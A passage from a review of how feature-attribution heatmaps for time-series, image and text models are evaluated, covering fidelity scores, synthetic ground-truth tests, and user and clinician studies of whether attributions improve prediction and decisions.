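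The average gap was 0.22 for deletion ($p < 0.001$) and 0.27 for insertion ($p < 0.01$). Both results remained significant when Kechyn repeated the evaluation with five random seeds. But the standard deviations between series were 0.24 and 0.44, larger than the averages. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, the gap would be negative, meaning a random ranking did better than the attribution, for about 18% of series on deletion and 27% on insertion.

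The significance test could not reveal this, because it checks only whether the average differs from zero, and with enough series even a tiny difference is significant. With 1,000 series and the same standard deviation of 0.24, an average gap of 0.02 would be significant, although the attribution would be worse than random for nearly half of the series. Kechyn states that the result supports a claim about the method across many series, not the claim that it explains every series equally well.

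A shop manager who wants to know why the model predicts 520 tubs of ice cream has one series and one heatmap. The manager can infer from the average score that the heatmap is probably better than a random one, but not whether it is an exception. Running the deletion test on that forecast would help, but the manager would again face the problem of choosing replacement values.

Averages can also mislead about the model's behaviour. Kechyn compared the attribution on days with and without a promotion for 40 series. The median ratio was 1.02, so promotions made almost no difference for a typical series. A few extreme series raised the mean to 2.70, which on its own would suggest that the network relies heavily on promotions.

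### Better scores

Researchers have proposed scores to correct several of these faults. *TIMING* (2025) deals with contributions that cancel out. Suppose one point raises a prediction by 0.30 and another lowers it by 0.30. An attribution that ranks both highly is right, but masking them together leaves the prediction unchanged, so the attribution scores zero. *TIMING* instead masks the points one after the other and adds up the sizes of the changes, which gives 0.60.

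*F-Fidelity* (2024) proposes a score that addresses the problem of unfamiliar inputs. A good score should rank an explanation lower when someone deliberately adds noise to it. On Boiler, a time series dataset, the new score distinguished better explanations from worse ones, but two older scores did not. On two text datasets, the older and newer scores gave almost the same results, so unfamiliar inputs seem to be a smaller problem there.

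*TimeSliver* (2026) uses the older remedy of retraining on masked data. It keeps only the highest-ranked time points in the training and test sets, retrains four types of network and averages their accuracy. Turbé and colleagues' objection to retraining applies here too, because the score measures the retrained networks rather than the original model.

Šimić, Veas and Sabol (2025), in *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation*, also propose a new measure, after finding flaws in the one researchers most commonly use for time series. But a new score also needs checking. Löffler and colleagues warn that fidelity scores favour attribution methods that resemble the score's own calculation. For instance, a score that replaces whole stretches of signal will favour methods that highlight whole stretches. This is a particular concern when a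 paper introduces both a score and an attribution method that does well on it, as *TIMING* does.

### Known ground truth

Artificial signals can be used to check both scores and attributions. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) provides free software that adds a pattern to a background signal, records its position and measures how well an attribution finds the pattern. This measurement doesn't require perturbation. However, Baer warns that the model may learn a shortcut, an unintended difference between the classes that lies outside the pattern.

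Such a shortcut can arise easily. In the datasets with small and tall sine waves, the background noise had a standard deviation of 1 in both classes. The researchers standardised the data before training. If they scaled each series separately, the noise would have shrunk more in series with tall waves, because tall waves increase the spread. The noise outside the wave would then have a standard deviation of about 0.91 in the class with small waves and 0.75 in the class with tall ones. A network could classify the series from this difference alone. An accurate heatmap for that network would highlight the noise, and the localisation score would count the heatmap as wrong.

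Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, avoid this problem by deriving the ground truth from the model. They turn artificial pictures of birds into time series of up to 1,251 points by tracing each bird's outline and recording the distance from its centre to each point on the outline. To see how much a wing matters, they remove it from the picture, convert the new outline in the same way and measure how far the model's output changes. The training data include birds with missing parts, so the altered series resemble data the model was trained on.

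They compared five attribution methods with this ground truth. Similarity measures how much a method's distribution of importance overlaps with the ground truth's, and a perfect match scores 1. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well a method separates important points from the rest, and random guessing would score about 0.5.

| Method | Similarity | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.52 | 0.71 |
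| LIME | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| T-SHAP, sliding windows | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| T-SHAP, regions of interest | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.01 | 0.50 |

T-SHAP is a version of SHAP for stretches of a series. None of the methods came close to the ground truth, and only RISE and LIME separated important points from unimportant ones better than chance. The classifier was mediocre, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.63, but this matters little because the ground truth describes what the model does, even when its predictions are wrong.

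The ground truth still comes from perturbation, although a much cleaner form of it than usual. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues remove one part at a time, so if the model can recognise a bird from either its wing or its tail, removing one changes nothing and both are assigned an importance of zero. The procedure may also favour RISE, which similarly masks random stretches of the series and records the output.

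Artificial data can favour a method more directly. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) introduces a forecasting method and tests it on generated series whose determining inputs are known. This avoids the judgement calls of perturbing real data, but the generator shares the method's structural assumptions, including a repeating 24-step cycle whose phase the method receives as an input. Success on these series shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, but real sales or heartbeat data may not satisfy them.

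Tests with known ground truth are therefore most useful for ruling scores out. If a score can't separate good attributions from bad ones when the right answer is known, there is little reason to trust it on real data. Passing such a test is weaker evidence that a score measures fidelity, because real signals are more complicated than noise with one added wave.

### Why inspection cannot repair the measurement

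These failures weaken the case for relying on scores alone, but they don't show that people would measure fidelity any better. A person looking at a heatmap can judge only its plausibility, and Jacovi and Goldberg cite a study in which even experts put too much trust in explanations with no guarantee of fidelity.

In the sine wave example, adding a human judge would not settle a disagreement between scores. Suppose a person knows where the tall wave is and sees two heatmaps, one that highlights the wave and one that highlights the noise around it. The person would prefer the first, and the localisation score would also rank it higher. If the network had learned the difference in noise, both would be wrong because both compare the heatmap with where the answer ought to be. Asking a hundred people would make the result more precise but no more accurate, because they would all make the same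 mistaken assumption.

People can improve the measurement in other ways. A cardiologist can help a researcher choose better replacements by pointing out that an altered ECG no longer looks like a possible heartbeat. In the invented ambulance example, someone who knows the equipment might suspect the electrical hum and suggest filtering it out as a test. In both cases, the evidence about fidelity still comes from the model's output.

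## Whether more accurate attributions help people predict the model

A fidelity score, even a perfect one, does not measure whether people learn more about a model from more accurate attributions. Testing this requires attributions of known accuracy, which are hard to obtain for real models. In March 2026, Baer and colleagues solved this problem by constructing the signals, the classifier and the heatmaps themselves. They set the heatmaps' accuracy at four levels and measured how well 200 people could predict the classifier's decisions.

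### Curves with a hidden peak or valley

Each curve had 200 time points and was the sum of two parts:

$$x = n + f$$

The first part, $n$, was a random walk, which moves up or down by a small random amount at every step. The second part, $f$, was zero except in a window of 30 points, where it formed a peak of height 1 or a valley of depth 1. A peak made the curve Class A and a valley made it Class B. The window could be anywhere in the curve. With Baer and colleagues' step size of 0.15, a random walk typically drifts by about 0.8 over 30 points, so the curves were full of accidental peaks and valleys about as large as the real one. Someone who saw only the curve would rarely know which peak or valley decided the class.

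The classifier was simulated rather than trained, though participants believed they were predicting an AI. It always gave the class that matched the hidden pattern. With a real network, participants might have predicted poorly because the network made mistakes, the attribution was wrong or the score was faulty. The network might also have used only one edge of the peak, or a shortcut outside it. The simulated classifier removed these possibilities, because Baer and colleagues knew exactly which 30 points had determined each decision.

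They started each heatmap with the true window, then, for three of the four groups, shifted it left or right at random. A shift of 4.5 points on average leaves 85% of the highlight on the true window, a shift of 9 leaves 70%, and 13.5 leaves 55%. They added random noise to 30% of the time points and smoothed the result to make it look like the output of a real attribution method. The heatmaps for all four groups were equally noisy and bright, and differed only in where the colour was.

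Even a fully accurate heatmap showed only where the decisive pattern was. To predict the model's answer, participants had to look at the curve under the colour and see whether the pattern was a peak or a valley. The heatmaps stayed on the screen during the test, so if the colour had always been on the left for Class A, participants could have made perfect predictions without looking at the curve.

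Baer and colleagues recruited people online who had at least a bachelor's degree and randomly assigned them to the four groups. Everyone first predicted the class of 20 training curves, saw the classifier's decision after each one, and had to work out the rule for themselves. They then predicted another 20 curves without feedback, and their accuracy on these was the main result. Each class made up half of the curves, so guessing would give an average accuracy of 0.5. Perfect accuracy may have been impossible even for someone who knew the rule, because the random walk sometimes obscured the pattern.

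### Average accuracy in the four groups

| Highlight on the true window | People | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Mean errors in 20 curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 0.237 | 6.2 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 0.179 | 7.5 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 0.131 | 9.1 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 0.125 | 9.5 |

Baer and colleagues planned five comparisons between these groups before collecting the data, and they ran two tests on each. The first was an ordinary significance test of whether the less accurate heatmaps reduced people's accuracy at all. A nonsignificant result could mean that there was no loss or that the study was too small to detect one.

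The second test, a non-inferiority test, helps tell these cases apart. It assumes that the loss is at least 0.10, which is two extra errors in 20 curves, and checks whether the data are inconsistent with that assumption. If they are, any loss is probably smaller than 0.10.

| Comparison | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval | Loss detected? | Loss of 0.10 or more ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
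| 100% to 85% | −0.066 | −0.148 to 0.017 | No | No |
| 100% to 70% | −0.146 | −0.222 to −0.070 | Yes | No |
| 100% to 55% | −0.165 | −0.240 to −0.090 | Yes | No |
| 85% to 70% | −0.081 | −0.142 to −0.019 | Yes | No |
| 70% to 55% | −0.019 | −0.070 to 0.032 | No | Yes |

People were randomly assigned to groups that differed only in the position of the colour. The losses at 70% and 55% are therefore good evidence that less accurate heatmaps made people worse at predicting the classifier. Baer and colleagues call the three detected losses "meaningful", but they mean only that the first test detected a loss and the second could not rule out a loss of 0.10 or more. The drop from 85% to 70% may well be smaller than 0.10.

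The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. The data are compatible with three more errors in 20 curves at 85%, but also with no loss, so they do not show that readers can tolerate heatmaps that are 15% off. Baer and colleagues consider differences of this size plausible between real attribution methods, though nobody knows where current methods would fall on their scale. The experiment therefore does not settle whether improving attributions from 85% to 95% would help readers.

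### Threshold or steady decline

People's predictions of the model became less accurate as the accuracy of the attributions fell from 100% to 70%, then hardly changed below 70%. Baer and colleagues see this as a sign of a threshold in that range, below which further errors in the attributions make little difference.

The lack of change from 70% to 55% is weaker evidence for a threshold than it seems. The 70% group scored 0.544, which was already just 0.044 above chance. A further drop of 0.10 would have put the 55% group below chance, so the non-inferiority test was very likely to rule out such a drop. The spread of the scores also suggests that most people in both groups were guessing. The standard deviations were 0.131 and 0.125, compared with the roughly 0.112 expected if everyone had guessed on all 20 curves.

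The averages fit a steady decline about as well. Between 100% and 70% overlap, mean accuracy fell by roughly 0.005 for each percentage point. A straight line with this slope reaches chance (0.5) at an overlap of about 61%, and accuracy would not fall further below that level. If the decline is steady, every improvement in a heatmap above that level helps people predict the model a little better. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that four levels cannot determine the shape of the relationship, and suggest testing more levels between 70% and 100%. An easier task would also help, because participants would score further above chance at the lower levels.

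The position of the highlight may explain why the 55% group learned so little. A shift of 13 or 14 points puts the middle of the peak or valley at the edge of the highlight. The highlight covers a falling slope if it moves right over a peak or left over a valley. Someone who looked only at the highlighted part would have seen rising and falling slopes for both classes and could not have told them apart.

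### Differences between people

With fully accurate heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 test curves correctly, an accuracy of 0.8 or more. If all 51 had been guessing, the expected number would have been 0.3, so these people had clearly learned something. Many of the others remained near chance. The group's mean accuracy was 0.690, which means the other 28 people averaged at most about 0.60, so the mean describes few of the participants well.

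In the groups with 70% and 55% overlap, nobody scored above 0.75. With less accurate heatmaps, fewer people could predict the classifier well and the rest stayed near chance, rather than everybody doing slightly worse. Baer and colleagues take this as further support for a threshold, but a gradual fall in the number of successful learners would look much the same.

The group with accurate heatmaps learned quickly, and its average accuracy was clearly above chance by the seventh training curve. Average accuracy in the other three groups was never clearly above chance during training.

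Heatmaps with a perfect localisation score did not ensure that people understood even a rule as simple as "peak or valley", and it is unclear why so many failed. Some seem to have ignored the curve. When Baer and colleagues asked participants afterwards what pattern the AI had used, six people in this group mentioned only the highlighted areas, not the line beneath them. Others may have made little effort, which is hard to check in an online study.

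#### Naming the rule

Two coders sorted the answers about the AI's pattern into three categories. They counted an answer as correct if it mentioned local peaks or troughs, and as incorrect if it named something else, such as an overall trend. The third category was for people who found no pattern or described only the heatmap.

| Highlight on the true window | Correct rule | Incorrect rule | No rule |
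|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14 | 31 | 6 |
| 85% | 17 | 25 | 9 |
| 70% | 4 | 37 | 9 |
| 55% | 2 | 33 | 13 |

Few people named the rule in any group, but far more did at 85% and 100% than at the lower levels. These counts support a threshold better than the averages do, because the number of correct answers did not fall from 100% to 85%.

People who predicted the model well often did not name the correct rule. Of the 23 who reached 0.8 with accurate heatmaps, 12 named the correct rule, nine named a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Most people who named the correct rule with accurate heatmaps also predicted well (12 of 14 reached 0.8), but at 85% overlap only 8 of 17 did.

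Part of this mismatch may be due to the measurement. Shapes in an abstract curve are hard to describe, so some participants may have known the rule without being able to put it into words. The coders also had to accept brief answers, and someone who merely wrote "peaks" may not have understood much. But some participants may have learned how to respond to the coloured region without correctly understanding how the AI decided. Under forward simulation, they would count as having understood the model, even though they would explain it incorrectly to a colleague.

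### Self-reported understanding

Participants also rated five statements about the explanations, for example that they were helpful or that they made clear how the AI worked. Among participants shown accurate heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the 70% group, 40% agreed, and in the 55% group, 37% did, although hardly anyone in these two groups could predict the classifier.

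Averaged over the four groups, the ratings correlated strongly with each other (0.65 to 0.83), but none correlated above 0.24 with accuracy in the test. People who found the explanations helpful also tended to find them satisfying and complete, whether or not they had learned anything from them.

The link was somewhat stronger with fully accurate heatmaps, where the correlations with accuracy ranged from 0.28 to 0.43. In the other groups, most correlations were close to zero. A lack of successful participants can't fully explain these weaker correlations, because the 85% group still included people with high scores.

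Baer and colleagues also split the group with accurate heatmaps by whether participants' own accuracy was above or below 0.8. Ratings and accuracy had correlations of 0.21 to 0.33 among the 23 people above 0.8, and of −0.15 to 0.10 among the 28 below. This finding is tentative, because both subgroups are small and splitting a group by the outcome makes correlations within each subgroup hard to interpret. If it holds up, self-reports are least informative about the people who have misunderstood the model, whom researchers most need to identify. Self-reports would also be a poor way to discover that a heatmap is inaccurate, because they track understanding only when the heatmap is accurate.

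### How far the experiment applies

The experiment used one rule, which depended on a short stretch of a single signal. A cardiologist reading an ECG has to consider several leads and waves at once, and a model may combine them in ways that are much harder to guess. But a cardiologist also knows what the waves mean, whereas Baer and colleagues deliberately chose a task where prior knowledge couldn't help. That expertise might make up for an inaccurate heatmap, or it might lead the cardiologist to see the expected pattern in it.

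The heatmaps also contained only one kind of error beyond the common noise. Real attribution methods make others, such as spreading colour over the whole signal or putting too much on tall spikes. A heatmap with 70% of its colour on the peak and the rest scattered thinly along the curve would have the same overlap as one shifted sideways, but readers might find the peak much more easily.

Every group saw a heatmap, so the results don't show how people would have done without one. The groups at 70% and 55% may have learned nothing because their heatmaps contained too little information, or because the colour drew their attention away from the right place. The difference matters to a hospital choosing between an imperfect heatmap and none.

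Finally, the simulated AI was always right, so a heatmap that was accurate about the AI was also accurate about the task. In the invented ambulance example, a heatmap that was accurate about the AI would highlight the hum, and so would be inaccurate about the task. Baer and colleagues suggest varying the accuracy of the AI and of the explanation separately, to see whether people notice flawed reasoning when a heatmap reveals it.

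### Studies with images

Earlier researchers compared attribution methods on photographs and checked whether the methods with better scores also helped people more. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran the largest of the studies considered here. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the results of 723 after screening. Some participants saw images with a model's predictions and heatmaps, then predicted the model's output for new images without heatmaps. Other groups saw no heatmaps, or saw maps of visually striking areas made without using the model.

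The benefit of seeing attributions depended on the task. One model distinguished huskies from wolves using the background, such as snow or grass. After three rounds of training, people who had seen Grad-CAM heatmaps predicted its output correctly 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for those without heatmaps. Three of the six attribution methods also significantly improved people's predictions on a task with leaves from two plant families. None of the six methods helped people predict when a model would confuse two species of fox.

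Colin and colleagues found no evidence that a better perturbation score made a method more useful. In the two tasks where heatmaps helped, the least useful methods were among those with the best scores. They suspect that heatmaps didn't help with the foxes because they show where to look but not what to look for. A highlighted ear is little help if both species have similar ears. Their measurements fit this idea, since heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked more alike. Right and left bundle branch block pose the same difficulty on an ECG.

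People who saw heatmaps unrelated to the model did slightly worse than the group without heatmaps on the dogs and foxes, but slightly better on the leaves. Colin and colleagues conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than no explanation, which is a stronger claim than these small differences support.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, used localisation scores instead. They asked 320 laypeople and 11 experts to decide whether a model had labelled a photograph correctly. The laypeople saw the model's confidence, either alone or with a heatmap or similar photographs. The correlation between a heatmap's localisation score and people's accuracy never exceeded 0.22 and was close to zero in most cases. People were often right even when the heatmap barely overlapped the object.

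This is not surprising, because anyone who recognises a bird can judge the label "bird" without a heatmap. On a mixture of ordinary and deliberately manipulated photographs of everyday things, people were right 72.4% of the time when they saw only the model's confidence, 72.6% with Grad-CAM, and 72.1% with a map made without using the model. Since the heatmaps made so little difference, how accurate they were could hardly have made more. The task also differed from forward simulation, because people judged whether the model was right instead of predicting its output.

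*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared self-reports, people's performance and computational scores in one study. The 166 participants had degrees in information or communication technology. Each saw heatmaps from one of three methods, estimated how often an image classifier was right for a given kind of object, and predicted which of six further images it would classify correctly.

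| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimating the classifier's accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single images | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Computational scores on which the method was best (of seven) | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Trust and satisfaction hardly differed between the groups, but people performed best with Grad-CAM, while Guided Backpropagation had the best computational scores. Guided Backpropagation's heatmaps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights, so its good scores are questionable even without the human results.

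Grad-CAM's advantage was small and may have come from how the heatmaps were displayed. Kares and colleagues laid Grad-CAM's colours over the photograph, as is customary, and LIME's highlights over a faint copy of it, but they showed Guided Backpropagation's highlights with no photograph underneath. The original photograph also appeared above every heatmap, but people in the Guided Backpropagation group had to match the two themselves.

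Kares and colleagues also checked whether people did better on images where the same method's heatmaps scored better, which avoids this problem. The results were contradictory. For Guided Backpropagation, people's estimates were more accurate on images where one perturbation score was better, but less accurate where another was better. There were only 12 kinds of object, and some were probably easier to judge than others for reasons unrelated to the heatmaps.

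These studies give good reason to doubt that a higher score makes an explanation more useful, but they can't show whether fidelity itself matters. The methods they compared differ in sharpness, clutter and colour as well as in fidelity, and any of these differences could have helped or hindered people. The scores also may not measure fidelity well. Finally, what people already know about a photograph can hide any harm from a poor explanation. Colin and colleagues reduced this problem by including many images that the model had got wrong, so that participants could not succeed just by recognising the animal.

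Baer and colleagues did find an effect of accuracy when they fixed the appearance of the heatmaps and used curves that nobody could read unaided. The effect was clear only when the difference in accuracy was large, whereas the image studies often compared methods with similar scores. The weak correlations in the image studies are therefore compatible with a real benefit from much more accurate attributions.

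People shown heatmaps over images sometimes predict the model better than chance, but the benefit is unreliable. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of user studies, reports chance-level predictions for some attribution methods and some kinds of object. Heatmaps did worse than a simple display of the model's confidence in most comparisons.

### Studies with text

Text can avoid some of the problems with photographs. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), by Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, used models that detect fake hotel reviews. People are right only about 60% of the time on this task, so the 173 participants had little useful knowledge of their own to rely on. They saw 20 training reviews, with highlights showing which words had influenced the model, and then 10 test reviews without highlights.

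One of the models simply added up a weight for each word in the review. Arora and colleagues could show people the actual weights, so the explanation was certain to be faithful to the model. People who saw the weights predicted the model correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for people who saw no explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For a second model, the neural network BERT, neither LIME nor Integrated Gradients improved predictions.

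As in the experiment with curves, perfectly faithful attributions did not guarantee understanding, but this time they did not help even a minority enough to raise the average noticeably. The rule's complexity probably matters. A person can look for a single peak, but can't easily add up the weights of a hundred words. Arora and colleagues mention another study in which people could predict a linear model with two inputs but not one with eight.

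*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) compared scores with people's opinions instead of their predictions. In the study, 75 people rated answers from 15 question-answering systems, along with the sentences each system gave in support. Most correlations between the ratings and the automatic scores were below 0.5. Among later systems, the ratings were also less closely related to the score used for public rankings, perhaps because developers had begun to aim for that score. This trend is uncertain because there were only five raters per system and ten real systems spread over several years. The ratings also measure how useful the explanations seemed, which was a poor guide to what people had learned in the experiment with curves.

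Editing an input to change the model's output may also be a useful test of understanding. Arora and colleagues asked participants to edit each review so that the model became less confident in its decision, without changing what the review said about the hotel. To help one group do this with BERT, they trained a simple word-counting model to imitate it and showed the group the words with the largest weights. On the test reviews, this group reduced BERT's confidence by an average of 23.6 percentage points, compared with 9.2 for people without explanations. They also reversed its decision in 31.6% of cases, compared with 12.4%.

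Yet this group was no better at predicting BERT's decisions. They had learned which words could shift BERT's decision in one direction, but not how all the words in a review would combine. The explanation that helped them was also approximate, because the simple model matched BERT's decisions on only 88.2% of reviews. Integrated Gradients, calculated from BERT itself, helped people edit reviews while the highlights were visible but gave no clear benefit once they were removed. A short list of words that mattered across many reviews was easier to remember and reuse than a new set of highlights for each review.

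## Whether practitioners can use attributions in their work

An attribution can teach practitioners something about a model without helping them make decisions in their work. A cardiologist has to decide whether to send a patient for an urgent procedure, and an engineer whether to stop a machine. The cardiologist rarely needs to predict what a model will output for the next ECG.

### Rating an attribution and acting on it

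Someone acts on an attribution if they make a different or better decision because of it. Suppose a model warns an engineer about a turbine and shows a heatmap over the bearing temperature. The engineer calls the heatmap very helpful and sends a technician, but has not acted on the heatmap, because the rules require sending a technician after any warning. A colleague finds the same heatmap ugly but notices that it highlights a jump too sudden for a real bearing, and acts on it by checking the sensor, which turns out to have a loose cable.

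To test whether an attribution improves people's decisions, a study has to record their decisions both with and without it. People must see the model's prediction in both cases, because the prediction alone can change a decision. The researcher also needs to know the right answer, or at least a good approximation to it, to tell whether a changed decision is a better one.

*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* lists several measures of this kind, such as how often people change a decision and how closely they follow a recommendation. In one study it covers, researchers counted how often explanations led people to change to a right decision and how often to a wrong one. Ratings are easier to collect and make up much of the evidence from practitioners.

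### Sleep scorers who revised their own work

One study of signals comes close to meeting these requirements. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) recruited eight professional sleep scorers, who search overnight recordings for arousals, brief disruptions of sleep visible in the brain waves. Doctors use the number of arousals to diagnose disorders such as sleep apnoea.

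A neural network suggested where arousals began. In the "black-box" conditions, the scorers saw only these suggestions. In the "white-box" conditions, they also saw DeepLIFT attributions, the network's confidence at each moment and the confidence threshold for making a suggestion. Sometimes the scorers had this help from the start. At other times they first marked a recording alone and then revised their marks with it, so Kraft and colleagues could compare each person's decisions before and after.

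Kraft and colleagues judged the revisions against two standards. The first was a consensus built from the unaided marks of all eight participants and the clinic's original labels. The scorers' average F1 score against this consensus was 0.57 both before and after they saw the suggestions ($p = 0.92$). They had changed many decisions, but the improvements and errors cancelled out. On average, each scorer found 13 more of the consensus arousals but also added 34 marks that were not in the consensus. One scorer added 80 such marks. Of the network's 210 suggestions, 137 were not in the consensus, and the researchers conclude that the scorers generally could not tell the correct suggestions from the incorrect ones.

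The second standard was the clinic's original labels, which Kraft and colleagues had also used to train the network. AI help significantly improved scoring against these labels ($p = 0.012$). When scorers used the AI to check their own work, their median performance was about 30% better with white-box help than with black-box help.

Both standards are biased. The consensus includes the participants' own unaided marks, so it favours the work they did before seeing the AI's suggestions. The clinic's labels favour the network and anyone who follows it. The experts barely agreed on where the arousals were, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.11, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The suggestions clearly moved the scorers towards the network's way of marking arousals, but it is uncertain whether this made the marks more correct.

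The 30% advantage of white-box help is hard to credit to the attributions, because the scorers saw them together with the confidence values and the threshold. A scorer could have ignored every attribution and accepted the high-confidence suggestions. Each condition also used a different patient's recording, so differences between the patients may explain some of the advantage.

The attributions themselves are also open to doubt. Kraft and colleagues added them up over many arousals and showed the scorers which signals most influenced the network. The top three were abdominal movement, pulse and chest movement, although clinical guidelines require every arousal to be visible in the brain waves. The network may have learned to detect arousals from breathing and pulse. But Kraft and colleagues used random noise as the reference input for DeepLIFT, and they warn that this may have distorted the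 attributions for some signals. They were willing to accept some unfaithful explanations because these would let them see whether the scorers noticed.

The explanations would have looked like a clear success if judged only by the scorers' ratings. The scorers overwhelmingly preferred the transparent version, even though it took them longer, and seven of the eight were willing to adopt the system with minor changes or none.

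### Drug doses and risk warnings in hospitals

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, measured physicians' treatment decisions. Each of 38 intensive care physicians treated six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in a room with a mannequin, a chart and a monitor showing vital signs. The physicians chose doses of fluids and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw an AI's recommendation, and chose again. Four of the six recommendations were safe, and the other two were extreme overdoses or underdoses. The screen also showed four explanations, one of which ranked the five inputs that contributed most to the recommendation.

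The physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones, so they could usually recognise a dangerous dose, but the explanations do not seem to have been the reason. Festor and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 19 of the physicians, who looked at unsafe recommendations 37% more often than at safe ones. They didn't look at the explanations, the chart or the monitor any more often when the recommendation was unsafe. They may have known from experience that the dose was wrong.

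Festor and colleagues also calculated how far each recommendation moved the dose:

$$\text{influence} = \frac{\text{final dose} - \text{initial dose}}{\text{recommended dose} - \text{initial dose}}$$

If a physician planned to give 100 millilitres of fluid an hour, saw a recommendation of 300 and settled on 150, the recommendation's influence would be 0.25, because the physician moved a quarter of the way towards it. Influence did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. A physician can reject a recommendation as a whole and still move some way towards it, so it is worth measuring both acceptance and influence.

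Every physician saw explanations, and the researchers had invented both the explanations and the recommendations. The experiment therefore can't show what real attributions would have added. The same set-up could show this if one group saw only the recommendations.

*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, July 2026) compared real explanations of a real model that estimates the risk that a hospital patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. The model uses 55 features recorded over time, such as heart rate and blood tests. Thirty-nine nurses and physicians each looked at five high-risk cases and ranked the five features they thought best showed the danger. They then saw an Integrated Gradients attribution, a counterfactual and a rule, in random order, and could change their ranking after each one. The rules took the form "if the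 heart rate is above 92 and the breathing rate is above 20, the risk is high".

| | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Increased my trust in the model" (−2 to +2) | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| "Increased my understanding of the model" (−2 to +2) | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| "I understood the explanation" (−2 to +2) | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Average number of features re-ranked | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
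| Average number of features or conditions shown | 5.6 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

Attributions came first on every measure, and Brown and colleagues recommend them as the main kind of explanation for clinicians. The result fits Schlegel and Keim's proposal to reserve attributions for domain experts. Laypeople in Jeyakumar and colleagues' study preferred examples to heatmaps, but Brown and colleagues did not offer examples as a choice.

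The first three rows are self-reports. The number of re-ranked features is closer to a measure of action, because it counts changes the clinicians made to an answer about the patient. But the average was below one, so they often left the ranking unchanged. Attributions also showed more features than the other explanations, which gave the clinicians more chances to change something.

More importantly, a changed ranking is not necessarily a better one, since nobody knew the correct order of the features. If the model relied on a feature for a bad reason, a clinician who moved it up the list would have a worse picture of the patient. The model had correctly identified all five patients as high risk, so the clinicians couldn't use an explanation to spot a false alarm. They also didn't choose a treatment, so we don't know whether the new rankings would have led them to order a different test or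 call for help sooner.

Interviews give even less direct evidence about decisions, although they can reveal what clinicians want. *INSIGHTS* (2026) showed three intensive care clinicians example time series that summarised how a heart rate prediction model behaved, then asked what they could observe about the model and whether such examples explained it completely. The answers can help a designer improve the summaries before anyone tests them on decisions.

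### Separating the attribution from the prediction

A doctor who sees a prediction and a heatmap together may make a better diagnosis because of the prediction alone. The reader study in *Cardiac MRI-informed electrocardiography enables biologically grounded cardiomyopathy detection* (2026) shows how much room a prediction can have to improve diagnosis. Six cardiologists read 403 ECGs, 260 of them from patients with cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. Their average accuracy was 64.6%, while the model alone reached 82.9%. When they reread the ECGs with the model's probability and diagnosis, but no heatmap, their performance improved. If the second reading had also included heatmaps, it would have been easy to credit them with the improvement. A third reading with heatmaps added would have shown whether they improved performance further.

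In *An explainable deep learning framework for biosensing data interpretation in biomedical engineering* (Yang, Huang and Zhang, 2026), six clinicians from cardiology and critical care classified 50 cases based on signals such as ECGs. Their accuracy was 74.2% with the AI's predictions alone and 83.5% when they also saw explanations, which consisted of heatmaps, uncertainty scores and a curve summarising the patient's state over time. With the explanations, they also took slightly less time per case (12.8 seconds instead of 14.3), and their trust in the AI rose from 2.9 to 4.1 out of 5.

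This is the most favourable result for explanations of signals in a diagnostic task, and the comparison is the right one. However, the model alone was about 92% accurate on this dataset. If the 50 cases were typical, a clinician who accepted every prediction would have got about 46 right, compared with 37 for the average clinician without explanations and 42 with them. The explanations could have raised accuracy just by making clinicians agree with the model more often, and a convincing heatmap unrelated to the model might have had the same effect.

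Yang and colleagues report only overall accuracy, not separate results for the model's right and wrong predictions, so it is unclear whether the explanations also helped clinicians catch its errors. They also showed the heatmaps together with the uncertainty scores, and clinicians could judge when to be careful from the scores alone.

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) tested an assistant with explanations on clinicians in nephrology (kidney medicine) and obstetrics. Accuracy was 10 percentage points higher with the assistant than without any AI, but this could easily be chance ($p = 0.619$). Five senior clinicians were more accurate with the assistant (80%, against 56% without it), but three junior clinicians were less accurate (60%, against 73%). Kraft and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the least experienced clinicians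 gained most from explanations. Groups of five and three are far too small to contradict that, but the two results are a reason not to assume that explanations help everyone equally. The clinicians valued the assistant's explanations more than its predictions, although the study could not establish that either made them more accurate.

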